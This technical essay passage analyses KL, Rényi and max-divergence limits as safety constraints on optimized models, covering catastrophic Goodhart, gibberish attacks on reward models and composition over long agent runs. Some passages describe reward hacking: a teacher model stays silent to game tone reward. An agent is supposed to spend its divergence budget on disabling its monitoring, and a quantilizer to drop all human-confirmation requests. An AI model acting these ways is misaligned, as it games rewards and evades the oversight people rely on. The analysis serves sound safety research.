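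The order-2 limit caps the average of the density ratio itself, here at 10. Harmful answers with a probability of 20.3% and a ratio of 203,000 would add about 41,000 to that average. Their probability must fall to 0.3% to meet the limit, which lowers their ratio to 3,000 and their contribution to 9.

A developer could compensate with a smaller KL budget, but keeping this harm below one in 100,000, as max-divergence does, would require a budget of 0.000014 nats. That budget leaves almost no room for optimization and is far below the sampling error of about 0.01 nats in the bathroom example.

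These figures are all worst cases. A policy whose 2.3 nats of KL divergence come from a friendlier tone may not raise the harm rate at all, but KL divergence alone doesn't distinguish it from a policy that causes harm in a fifth of its answers.

### When some harms are worse than others

The probability of harm is a sufficient measure only if all harmful outputs are about equally bad. Otherwise the developer also needs a limit on the expected loss. Let L(y) ≥ 0 be the loss that output y causes.

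Under a max-divergence limit of ε, the expected loss grows by at most a factor of e^ε, by the same argument that bounds a quantilizer's hidden loss. This requires only that the loss has a finite mean under the baseline.

For a Rényi limit of D at order α, we can repeat the Hölder proof of the event bound, with the factor b multiplied by L(y) and the sum taken over all outputs. This gives

Σ Q(y) L(y) ≤ e^((α−1)D/α) × ( Σ P(y) L(y)^(α/(α−1)) )^((α−1)/α).

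This is finite if the loss raised to the power α/(α−1) has a finite mean under the baseline. At α = 2 the power is 2, so the condition is a finite mean square. At α = 10 the power is about 1.11, so the condition is only slightly stronger than a finite mean.

KL requires much more. If we treat the loss as a reward, the formula for the best penalized reward gives, for every β above 0,

Σ Q(y) L(y) ≤ βK + β ln Σ P(y) e^(L(y)/β).

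The right-hand side is finite only if the loss L has an exponential moment, meaning that e^(L/β) has a finite mean under the baseline for some β.

The three conditions differ because each limit has a different worst policy. Under KL, that policy's density ratio to the baseline grows exponentially with the loss. Under a Rényi limit, the ratio grows like the power 1/(α−1) of the loss above some threshold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reward maximization. Under max-divergence, the ratio cannot exceed the cap. The expected loss is the baseline average of the loss times this ratio, so it involves an exponential of the loss under KL, the loss to the power 1 + 1/(α−1) = α/(α−1) under Rényi, and the loss itself under max-divergence.

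Suppose a trading program's baseline loses more than x dollars on a trade with probability x^(−3), for every x above 1. The baseline's mean loss is $1.50. If no density ratio may exceed 10, the worst policy draws only from the worst tenth of outcomes, and its mean loss is about $3.20. For an order-2 Rényi limit of ln 10, the Hölder formula caps the mean loss at about $5.50. Under a KL limit, the mean loss has no maximum, because the tail of the loss is so heavy that no exponential moment exists. The table shows three policies that make huge losses more common and otherwise match the baseline.

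| Size of loss | Baseline probability | New probability | KL, nats | Order 2, nats | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.1 | 1.75 | 16.1 | $151 |
| Over $1 million | 10^(−18) | 0.001 | 0.034 | 27.6 | $1,500 |
| Over $1 billion | 10^(−27) | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 39.1 | $15,000 |

From the first row to the last, the mean loss grows a hundredfold and the order-2 divergence rises, but the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

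### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the same thing can happen with any heavy-tailed quantity. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above 0. For any such distribution with a finite mean, there is another whose mean is arbitrarily large and whose KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small.

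The proof again uses the policy with two density ratios, this time raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean, because a probability of c/t now falls on values above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed X, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, however large c is.

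A second theorem extends the result to language models, where the heavy-tailed quantity is the reward for a finished text. The policy multiplies the probability of each text by one factor if its reward exceeds t and by another if it does not. There are always token probabilities that produce this distribution.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reward errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the baseline. The true utility of these policies stays close to the baseline's, because a tiny KL divergence can only slightly change the mean of a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for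 it. "Catastrophic" is a little misleading, since such a policy is about as good as the baseline.

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a selection rule that exploits a heavy tail of rewards without requiring a chosen threshold. Applied to a language model, the rule draws n outputs from the baseline with probability 1/ln n and returns the one with the highest reward. Otherwise, the model answers as the baseline would. The KL divergence from the baseline is at most 1 nat for any n. If the baseline's probability of a reward above x is e^(−√x), the mean reward grows without limit, in proportion to ln n.

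These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward and a fixed penalty weight β, the objective has no maximum, because the rescaling factor Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite. In that case, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, perhaps along with true utility. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target, though their argument is informal. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward's errors and how extreme each exploit is. It can raise the reward with more extreme exploits and stay within the target by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, lowering that quality reduces the reward less.

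A model with a limited context length has finitely many outputs, so its reward is bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a good guide if the reward's distribution looks heavy-tailed up to very large values, as in the first rows of the trading table.

### When errors are light-tailed and independent

KL does better if the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when true utility has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy then grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. (The theorem as printed omits independence, but their discussion lists it as a requirement.)

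This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. It multiplies the baseline probability of each output by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If the true utility V and the error X are independent, the error's factor cancels from the distribution of V, and true utility shifts exactly as if the reward had no error. The error still adds to the KL divergence. For example, if V and X are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the divergence comes from raising the error.

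This argument requires Z to be finite for every β. That holds for bell curves but not for every distribution the paper counts as light-tailed. If the reward's tail falls like e^(−x), Z is infinite for every β up to 1, so the optimal policy that the theorem describes does not exist for those values.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, true reward fell under heavy optimization even though reward models usually look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on utility, because outputs with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention that those particular reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

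### Measurements of reward tails

Researchers can't measure the tail of the error directly without knowing the true utility, so they mostly measure the tail of the reward. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and the utility could in principle cancel.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They first used the models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores closely followed a bell curve. Starling's had a heavier tail, but the tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the theorem's sense. Starling's scores looked light-tailed on a more realistic baseline of 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

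A sample of this size contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 30,000, and the policies in the theorem rely on much rarer ones. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs, using a program that changes tokens step by step to increase the score. The best input scored 2.24, but Llama's probability of writing it was only e^(−1,340). Suppose a policy returned this text 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama. Its KL divergence would be

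0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats.

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, which would make the divergence negative, but its total of 13.35 is correct. Its figure of 0.0257 for the gain in reward is right if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, but the printed formula subtracts 0.3329, which gives 0.0190. With either figure, exploiting this text gains very little reward for the divergence it uses, since a policy with the same divergence could raise the mean reward by about 5.2 standard deviations if rewards follow a bell curve.

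Under a KL penalty, a text with extra reward Δ becomes common only if Δ is about β × ln(1/P(y)) or more. For the text above to become common, β would have to be below 0.002. These thresholds apply to a single text. If many variants also score highly, their combined probability is higher, so a smaller Δ is enough to make the set common.

More recent searches have found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce text that a leading reward model would overrate. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish with average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. The search used no KL penalty, so it shows how wrong the reward can be but not how heavy its tail is under a normal baseline. If one of these texts had a baseline probability of e^(−5,000),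 a 26-point advantage would make it common only for β below about 0.005.

Recent evidence on ordinary text agrees with the 2024 results. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored 5,000 completions of each. The bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail fitted a bell curve well. Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts those models were trained for.

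Rewards tied to events in the world may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are known to be. Clipping a trading agent's reward to a fixed range would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the agent would then have no incentive to increase very large gains or reduce very large losses.

### Training with artificially heavy tails

To test whether training can find the bad policies, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a deliberately faulty proxy reward. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty to aim for 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" too often. By the end, its answers were almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward had passed a billion. The researchers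 caution that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They made the reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing how answers rank. They used a second, stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. As the policy moved away from the baseline, the second model's score rose and then collapsed under KL, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties. They found the same pattern at orders 2 and 4 when they let a model search for gibberish, as in the attack described above. In that test, the extreme rewards come from the reward model's own errors.

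The results fit the theory, since a Rényi limit of any order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite for all the tails tested. But the comparison used the same penalty weight, β = 1, at every order. A policy's Rényi divergence at these orders is at least as large as its KL divergence, and often much larger, so the higher orders held the policy back more strongly. Some of the Rényi runs may have avoided the collapse because the policy never moved far enough to reach it. Tuning β separately for each order would have been a fairer test.

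### A capped ratio doesn't guarantee a benefit

Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that samples from the baseline but keeps only outputs with a proxy reward of at least t. This is a quantilizer whose fraction q is the baseline probability of reaching t, so it causes any given harm at most 1/q times as often as the baseline does.

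The cap does not guarantee any benefit, however. Suppose the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as t rises, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to the baseline's average, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an output of ordinary quality. Since 1/q keeps growing, the developer loses more and more protection against harm and in the end gains nothing. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the selected outputs grows without limit.

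They illustrated this with Best-of-N on artificial data, with N up to 65,536 and an error that usually had half the standard deviation of the true utility. With a bell-curve error, utility kept rising with N. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first but in five of six cases began to fall when N was between about 100 and 1,000. With a heavy-tailed error of infinite variance, selection never clearly improved utility. So moderate selection can help even when the outcome is bad as N grows without bound.

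If errors depend on true utility, the outcome can be worse than the baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong form. The true goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when the goal is low. Selecting on a high proxy score drives the average goal towards zero, its worst possible value. The average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this example a large error is then stronger evidence of a low goal.

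Light tails don't remove the problem either. Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a goal and an error that are normally distributed and may be correlated. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the goal's share of a very high score is (a+c)/(a+b+2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive share. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, the share is negative and selection makes the goal worse.

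Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of utility. Utility follows a standard bell curve. The proxy's error follows a wider bell curve centred on zero when utility is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. They state that the average utility of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It goes to 1 instead, because among outputs with utility between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The example still supports their point, since average utility approaches only 1 even though much better outputs exist.

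Something similar can happen when a reward model picks among answers to a mathematics problem. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat Best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers have the higher mean μ_c but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ_w. A larger N helps at first because of the difference in means. Eventually the wider spread of the wrong answers dominates, and the probability of choosing a correct answer goes to zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

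N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this N is about 260. Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models are consistent with their theory. They also propose estimating this N during sampling, without knowing which answers are correct, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. The method would fail on problems where the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, and there a larger N does damage from the start.

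## How the limits add up over many steps and many uses

An agent that maintains software may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at the result. Shifts too small to notice in one action can accumulate, so the developer has to turn a limit on each action into a limit on the whole run.

Write a run of k steps as y = (y₁, …, y_k), and let the history at a given step be everything that happened before it, including what the agent observed. The world responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its probabilities cancel from the density ratio, which leaves a product with one factor per step:

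Q(y)/P(y) = Q(y₁)/P(y₁) × Q(y₂|history)/P(y₂|history) × … × Q(y_k|history)/P(y_k|history)

The log-ratio of a run is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its steps.

### The basic rules

Averaging this sum under Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

D_KL(Q‖P) = Σ over steps of the average, under Q, of the step's KL divergence given its history.

This is an equality. A step's divergence counts in proportion to how often Q reaches the history in question.

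Max-divergence limits add over steps under a stronger condition. If no action at step t can become more than e^(ε_t) times as likely as under the baseline, whatever the history, then no run of k steps can become more than e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k) times as likely.

Rényi limits of the same order also add if they hold after every history. For two steps, the sum in the definition of the divergence is

Σ Q(y₁)^α P(y₁)^(1−α) × [ Σ Q(y₂|y₁)^α P(y₂|y₁)^(1−α) ],

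where the inner sum runs over y₂. If the second step's divergence is at most D₂ after every y₁, the bracket never exceeds e^((α−1)D₂). What remains is at most e^((α−1)D₁), so the total divergence is at most D₁ + D₂, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove this together with a matching lower bound, which uses the smallest divergence at the second step instead of the largest. When the steps are independent, the two bounds coincide and the divergences add exactly.

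Averaging each step's divergence over histories is not enough to find the Rényi divergence of a whole run. Suppose that one run in a thousand reaches, at its second step, a situation where the optimized policy always takes an action with baseline probability e^(−10), and the two policies are otherwise identical. The second step's average divergence is then 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 nats at every order. The KL divergence of the whole run is also 0.01 nats, but the order-2 divergence is ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e^10), or about 3.1 nats.

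For (ε, δ) bounds, both numbers add, so k steps give a bound of (kε, kδ). We can show this by replacing the policy at each step with its trimmed version, which stays within the cap e^ε and differs from the original with probability at most δ. A run of the trimmed policy has a ratio of at most e^(kε), and it differs from a run of the original with probability at most kδ. A δ of one in a million per step therefore becomes 1% over 10,000 steps.

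### Ten thousand small steps

Suppose the baseline causes some harm in one run in a billion. Each run has 10,000 steps, and at each step the optimized policy may raise or lower the baseline's probability of any action by a factor of at most e^(0.01), or about 1%, whatever happened earlier in the run.

Simple addition gives a max-divergence of 100 nats for the run. The bound on the probability of harm is then e^100 × 10^(−9), which guarantees nothing because it is far above 1.

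*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) explains why this is so pessimistic. A run reaches the largest total ratio only if every step has the largest possible ratio. In the worst case, the actions at each step fall into two groups, one with a ratio of e^(0.01) and the other with e^(−0.01). Because probabilities must sum to 1 under both policies, Q can choose the first group only 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for P. A run that chooses the first group at every step has a probability of about 10^(−2,989) even under Q.

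In an ordinary run, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The average log-ratio per step is (0.5025 − 0.4975) × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.5 over the run. The standard deviation over the run is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A typical log-ratio for the whole run is between −1.5 and 2.5, far below 100.

### Advanced composition

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this observation into a theorem in 2010. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state it as follows. If each of k steps keeps its ratios between e^(−ε) and e^ε, the whole run satisfies an (ε_total, δ) bound for any δ above 0, with

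ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε √( 2k ln(1/δ) ).

The term kε(e^ε − 1) is an upper limit on the sum of the average log-ratios. The square root term allows for the total log-ratio exceeding its average by chance. A standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities shows that the excess is t or more with probability at most e^(−t²/(2kε²)). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses what to do at each step after seeing all earlier results, so it also covers agents that adapt.

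With δ = 10^(−6), ε_total is 1.005 + 5.257 = 6.26, which corresponds to a factor of e^6.26, or about 524. The probability of harm is therefore at most 524 × 10^(−9) + 10^(−6), or about 1.5 in a million. About two thirds of this bound comes from δ, and lowering δ to 10^(−7) reduces the bound to 0.9 in a million.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath improved the theorem as far as it can go. They show that the two-group policy is the worst case, so the smallest possible δ is its hockey-stick divergence. For every whole number i up to k/2, the run satisfies a bound with ε_total = (k − 2i)ε and

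δ = Σ C(k, j) × [ e^((k−j)ε) − e^((k−2i+j)ε) ] / (1 + e^ε)^k,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to i − 1 and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of k. Here j counts the steps that went to the disfavoured group. The first exponential in the bracket gives the probability of such runs under Q, and the other gives their probability under P multiplied by the permitted factor. If each step already has its own allowance δ₀, the total allowance becomes 1 − (1 − δ₀)^k (1 − δ).

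The sum is awkward to evaluate, so Kairouz and colleagues also offer a simpler formula. In this example, it replaces e^ε − 1 in the older theorem with (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which halves that term and gives ε_total = 5.76. The exact optimum is about 4.9. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) reports that, in other cases, advanced composition is 30–40% above the optimum and the simpler formula is about 20% above it. Bun and Steinke point out that computing the exact optimum is #P-hard when the steps have different limits, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

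### Keeping the whole budget curve

Bun and Steinke avoid choosing δ until the end. Building on a similar idea of Dwork and Rothblum, they define a limit called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which holds at every Rényi order above 1 at once:

D_α(Q‖P) ≤ ρα.

"Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds" (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proves that a two-sided max-divergence limit of ε implies D_α ≤ ρα for every α > 1, with ρ = ε²/2, and that the ρ values add over steps. Each of the 10,000 steps in the example has ε = 0.01 and so ρ = 0.00005, which gives ρ = 0.5 for the whole run and limits D_α to at most α/2. The greenhouse program that shifts its temperatures by one standard deviation has the same budget curve.

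The event bound can now use whichever order gives the lowest result. If p is the baseline probability of the harm and is below e^(−ρ), the best order is √(ln(1/p)/ρ), and the bound becomes

Q(E) ≤ exp( −( √ln(1/p) − √ρ )² ).

For a harm with p = 10^(−9) and ρ = 0.5, order 6.4 gives the tightest bound on the probability of harm, 0.38 in a million. The developer can also convert ρ into an (ε, δ) bound with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives ε = 5.76 here, but this again adds δ to the bound on the probability of harm.

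The true worst case is not far below the Rényi figure. The log-ratio of a run closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.5 under the baseline and 0.5 under the optimized policy. The most dangerous event consists of the runs with the highest log-ratios. If those runs start six standard deviations above the centre under the baseline, they start only five above the centre under the optimized policy.

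| Method | Limit on the whole run | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | ε = 100 | no useful limit |
| KL | 0.5 nats | 3.1% |
| Advanced composition, δ = 10^(−6) | ε = 6.26 | 1.5 in a million |
| Simpler formula of Kairouz and colleagues, same δ | ε = 5.76 | 1.3 in a million |
| Exact composition, same δ | ε = 4.9 | 1.1 in a million |
| Rényi, order 6.4 | 3.2 nats | 0.38 in a million |
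| Actual worst case | – | 0.29 in a million |

The KL row uses the same policies as the others. Bun and Steinke show that the two-sided limit keeps each step's KL divergence below ε²/2, so the total is at most 0.5 nats. Anyone who knows only this total has to allow for a policy in which all 0.5 nats go toward making the harm more likely.

Rényi accounting also works when the ratios have no cap. Suppose the greenhouse program makes 10,000 independent decisions and shifts each by 0.01 °C, with the standard deviation still one degree. The ratio at each step has no maximum, so advanced composition would first have to give every step its own allowance δ₀, whereas the Rényi divergences add up to α/2. Privacy engineers also work this way. *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking* (2026), for instance, adds up the Rényi privacy loss of every step, converts the total to δ once, and then picks the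 whole-number order that gives the smallest δ.

### How small the steps have to be

The example works because k times ε² is only 1. With a million steps of the same size, the worst-case log-ratio would be centred on 50 under Q and −50 under P, with a standard deviation of 10. The harm that the baseline causes once in a billion runs could then happen in more than 99.99% of the optimized system's runs.

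To keep the same guarantee over longer runs, the developer has to shrink ε in proportion to 1/√k. Simple addition would require 1/k. Bun and Steinke's conversion shows how large each step may be for a given target, since an (ε, δ) bound on the run holds whenever

ρ ≤ ( √(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √ln(1/δ) )².

*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* includes a lemma with the same formula. For a factor of 10 and a δ of one in a million, the right-hand side is 0.089. Spread over 10,000 steps, this allows the ratio at each step to differ from 1 by up to about 0.42%, compared with 0.023% under simple addition.

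### Why the limit has to hold in both directions

A safety limit usually caps only increases in probability, and such a one-sided cap gains nothing from advanced composition.

A quantilizer that discards the worst-scoring 1% of the baseline's probability at every step makes each remaining action 1/0.99 times as likely. Each action it takes therefore has a log-ratio of 0.01005, practically the same as the cap in the example. No action has a negative log-ratio to offset the others, so every run of 10,000 steps has a total log-ratio of 100.5.

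Steinke notes that adding the limits gives the exact total when the log-ratio at each step is certain to equal its maximum. This is impossible under a two-sided limit, because the log-ratio reaches its maximum with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), or 50.25% in the example.

The bound from advanced composition is false for the quantilizer. Under the baseline, the probability that a run contains none of the discarded actions is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44). The quantilizer raises this probability to 1, whereas the formula with ε = 6.26 would limit it to about one in a million.

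A small change at each step can add up to a harmful change over a whole run. Suppose the baseline agent asks a person for confirmation in 1% of its steps, or about a hundred times per run, and these requests score lowest because they take time. The quantilizer drops the lowest-scoring 1% of the baseline's actions at each step, so it never asks, even though it makes no single action more than about 1% likelier.

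A developer can still ban rare actions without adding much divergence. If the banned actions have a total baseline probability of m at a step, removing them and rescaling the rest adds −ln(1 − m), or about m, to the Rényi divergence at every order. If m is one in a million after every history, this adds 0.01 nats over 10,000 steps. The developer could then apply the two-sided limit to the remaining actions, relative to the rescaled baseline, and the harm bound of 0.38 in a million would rise by less than 1%. The confirmation requests would remain, because they are so common that banning them would add far more divergence.

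If the agent applies the exponential tilt from the theory of KL penalties to each step separately, the tilt automatically meets the two-sided limit. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 100, every log-ratio lies between −0.01 and 0.01. So over many small steps, tilting can have a much better guarantee than quantilizing with the same cap on increases.

### One budget for the whole run

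A developer can set one budget for the whole run, rather than a limit for each step, and let the optimizer decide where to use it. This is dangerous with KL because the agent can concentrate the budget on a single step. In a run of 10,000 steps, an agent with a budget of 0.5 nats can copy the baseline for 9,999 steps and use the whole budget on the other one. If that step offers an action with a baseline probability of one in a billion, the agent can take it with a probability of about 3%. A per-step max-divergence limit of 0.01 would have kept that probability to at most 1.01 in a billion.

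The agent can do even better by waiting for a rare opportunity, because under the chain rule the total KL divergence is an average over runs. Suppose one run in a hundred offers the agent a chance to disable its monitoring, and the baseline would take that chance with probability e^(−50). An agent that always takes it, and otherwise copies the baseline, has a KL divergence of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 nats from the baseline.

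Cohen and colleagues close this loophole by defining the KL limit over the worst sequence of observations instead of the average. If the opportunity comes from the outside world, the agent can then take it only about 1.1% of the times it arises, or in 0.011% of all runs. But the agent can still save its whole budget for the moment when it is most useful.

In their experiments, a language model used most of its divergence budget in the first few turns of a conversation. The model plays a teacher and earns reward when a simulated student's replies have a positive tone. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. After several silences, further silence becomes more likely under the baseline too, so continuing it adds very little divergence. With 10 nats, the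 teacher did the same thing less reliably. A language model that judged pairs of transcripts preferred the baseline's over the optimized teacher's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

The researchers also lengthened the conversations without raising the budget. The average divergence per token fell, but silences stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should look at total KL divergence, not the divergence per token. This seems right for KL, since the average per token can be low even when one large departure changes everything after it. A cap on every token's ratio also limits the whole conversation. With a cap of 0.01 nats per token, no conversation of 256 tokens could become more than e^2.56, or about 13, times as likely as under the baseline.

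A max-divergence limit on the whole run is safe whether the agent departs from the baseline gradually or all at once. If no run can become more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, then the total probability of the harmful runs can't grow more than tenfold either.

Such a budget is fairly easy to enforce when both policies' probabilities are available. A program adds up the log-ratios of the actions taken so far, and if the next step could push the total above the budget, it lets the baseline finish the run. With a budget of ln 10, the quantilizer that discards 1% per step can act for 229 steps before the baseline takes over. The two-sided policy can usually act for much longer, because steps with a negative log-ratio restore some of the budget. Even in its worst case, only about 6% of runs reach the limit within 10,000 steps. With the budget, a harm that the baseline causes once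 in a billion runs has a probability of at most one in 100 million, which is 38 times lower than the Rényi bound for the same policy without the budget.

### Many answers to many people

A chatbot may answer millions of people a day. If a single answer can cause the harm by itself, the developer can bound the total risk with the union bound and doesn't need a composition theorem. When each answer is harmful with probability at most q, the probability that at least one of n answers is harmful is at most nq, even if the answers are not independent.

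The factors in the earlier comparison of four limits also apply to the average number of harms, however many answers the system gives. If the baseline causes an average of one harm in a million answers, and no answer may become more than ten times as likely, the optimized policy causes at most ten on average. Multiplying the permitted factor by itself for each answer is correct for an event that depends on all the answers together, but it would give a bound on the average number of harms that is too loose to be useful.

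The union bound can also give a better limit than composition within a single run, if the developer knows more about the baseline. Suppose the baseline's probability of causing the harm is at most 10^(−13) at every step, after every history. Then a run of 10,000 steps, each with a cap of e^(0.01), causes the harm with probability at most 1.01 in a billion. This bound needs only a one-sided cap. But "every history" includes histories that only the optimized policy is likely to reach, and testing the baseline in its ordinary use provides little evidence about those.

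Other harms come from combining answers that are each harmless alone. In Steinke's example, an employer regularly receives a count of the employees getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises on the day a woman is hired, the employer can guess that she is pregnant. Someone could likewise ask a chatbot for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate conversations.

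The dataset reconstruction by Aloni Cohen, described earlier, exploits the same weakness. Repeating a question about a thousand times is enough to determine one bit with 99% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of consensus sampling. Their risk bound applies to each prompt separately, and leakage can accumulate over repeated calls. They also define harm as a set of unsafe outputs, which leaves out harms that arise from several interactions. With R = 5, one response leaks at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The 20-digit card number from their image experiment contains about 66 bits, so after 26 responses the bound no longer rules out a leak of the whole number.

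A developer could treat everything one user receives as a single run with a single budget. The composition rules would then apply, and the limit would have to be two-sided for the budget to grow only with the square root of the number of answers. But the system would have to recognize the same user across conversations, and a person with several accounts, or a group working together, would have several budgets.

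## How much useful optimization each limit leaves

Shrinking the budget makes any of these limits safer, but at zero the optimizer can only copy the baseline. A fair comparison therefore also has to count the reward that the best permitted policy earns. Under a KL limit, that policy is the exponential tilt of the baseline, while the other limits have optimal policies of a different shape.

### The best policy under each limit

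Under a max-divergence limit of ε, the best policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/M, where M = e^ε is the largest permitted density ratio.

A Rényi limit of order α caps the sum Σ P(y) r(y)^α, where r(y) is the density ratio. Moving a little more probability to an output earns its reward U(y) but raises the sum at a rate proportional to r(y)^(α−1). In the best policy, reward minus this cost must be the same for every output in use, because otherwise the optimizer could gain by shifting probability between two of them. This gives

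r(y) = c × (U(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for U(y) above t, and r(y) = 0 otherwise,

where the constants c and t make the probabilities add up to 1 and use the whole budget. At order 2, the ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold t. At order 10 it rises like a ninth root, which is almost flat, and for very large α it becomes the quantilizer's constant ratio. As α falls towards 1, the curve steepens into the exponential tilt.

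An (ε, δ) bound exempts a probability of δ from the cap. The best policy puts all of δ on the best output and spreads the remaining 1 − δ over the top-ranked outputs at M times their baseline probability. The exemption adds very little reward. Suppose the baseline's rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that no output scores above 5. With M = 10 and δ = 0.001, the exempt probability comes from the lowest-scoring outputs in the top tenth, which score about 1.28, so moving it to the best output raises the mean reward by only 0.001 × (5 − 1.28), or 0.0037. The same exemption can raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to one in a thousand.

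### The same budget

Now suppose every limit has a budget of ln 10 (2.30 nats) and the baseline's rewards follow the full bell curve. The table gives the best policy's mean reward under each limit, in standard deviations above the baseline's mean, and its density ratio for outputs with very high rewards.

| Limit | Mean reward | Ratio at a score of 3 | Ratio at a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.15 | 63 | 4,600 |
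| Rényi, order 2 | 1.87 | 22 | 44 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 1.77 | 11 | 12 |
| Max-divergence | 1.75 | 10 | 10 |

The KL policy gets about 22% more reward than the capped one by relying on extreme scores, which are the most likely to come from errors in the reward model.

The differences are much larger when useful outputs are rare. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 1% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. With the same budget, the success rate can rise to 10% under max-divergence, 31% under the order-2 limit and 64% under KL. The same calculation gave the highest probability of a rare harm, because a divergence depends only on probabilities and not on whether an output is good or bad. A limit that prevents a rare harm from becoming common therefore restricts a rare success in the same way.

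### The same guarantee

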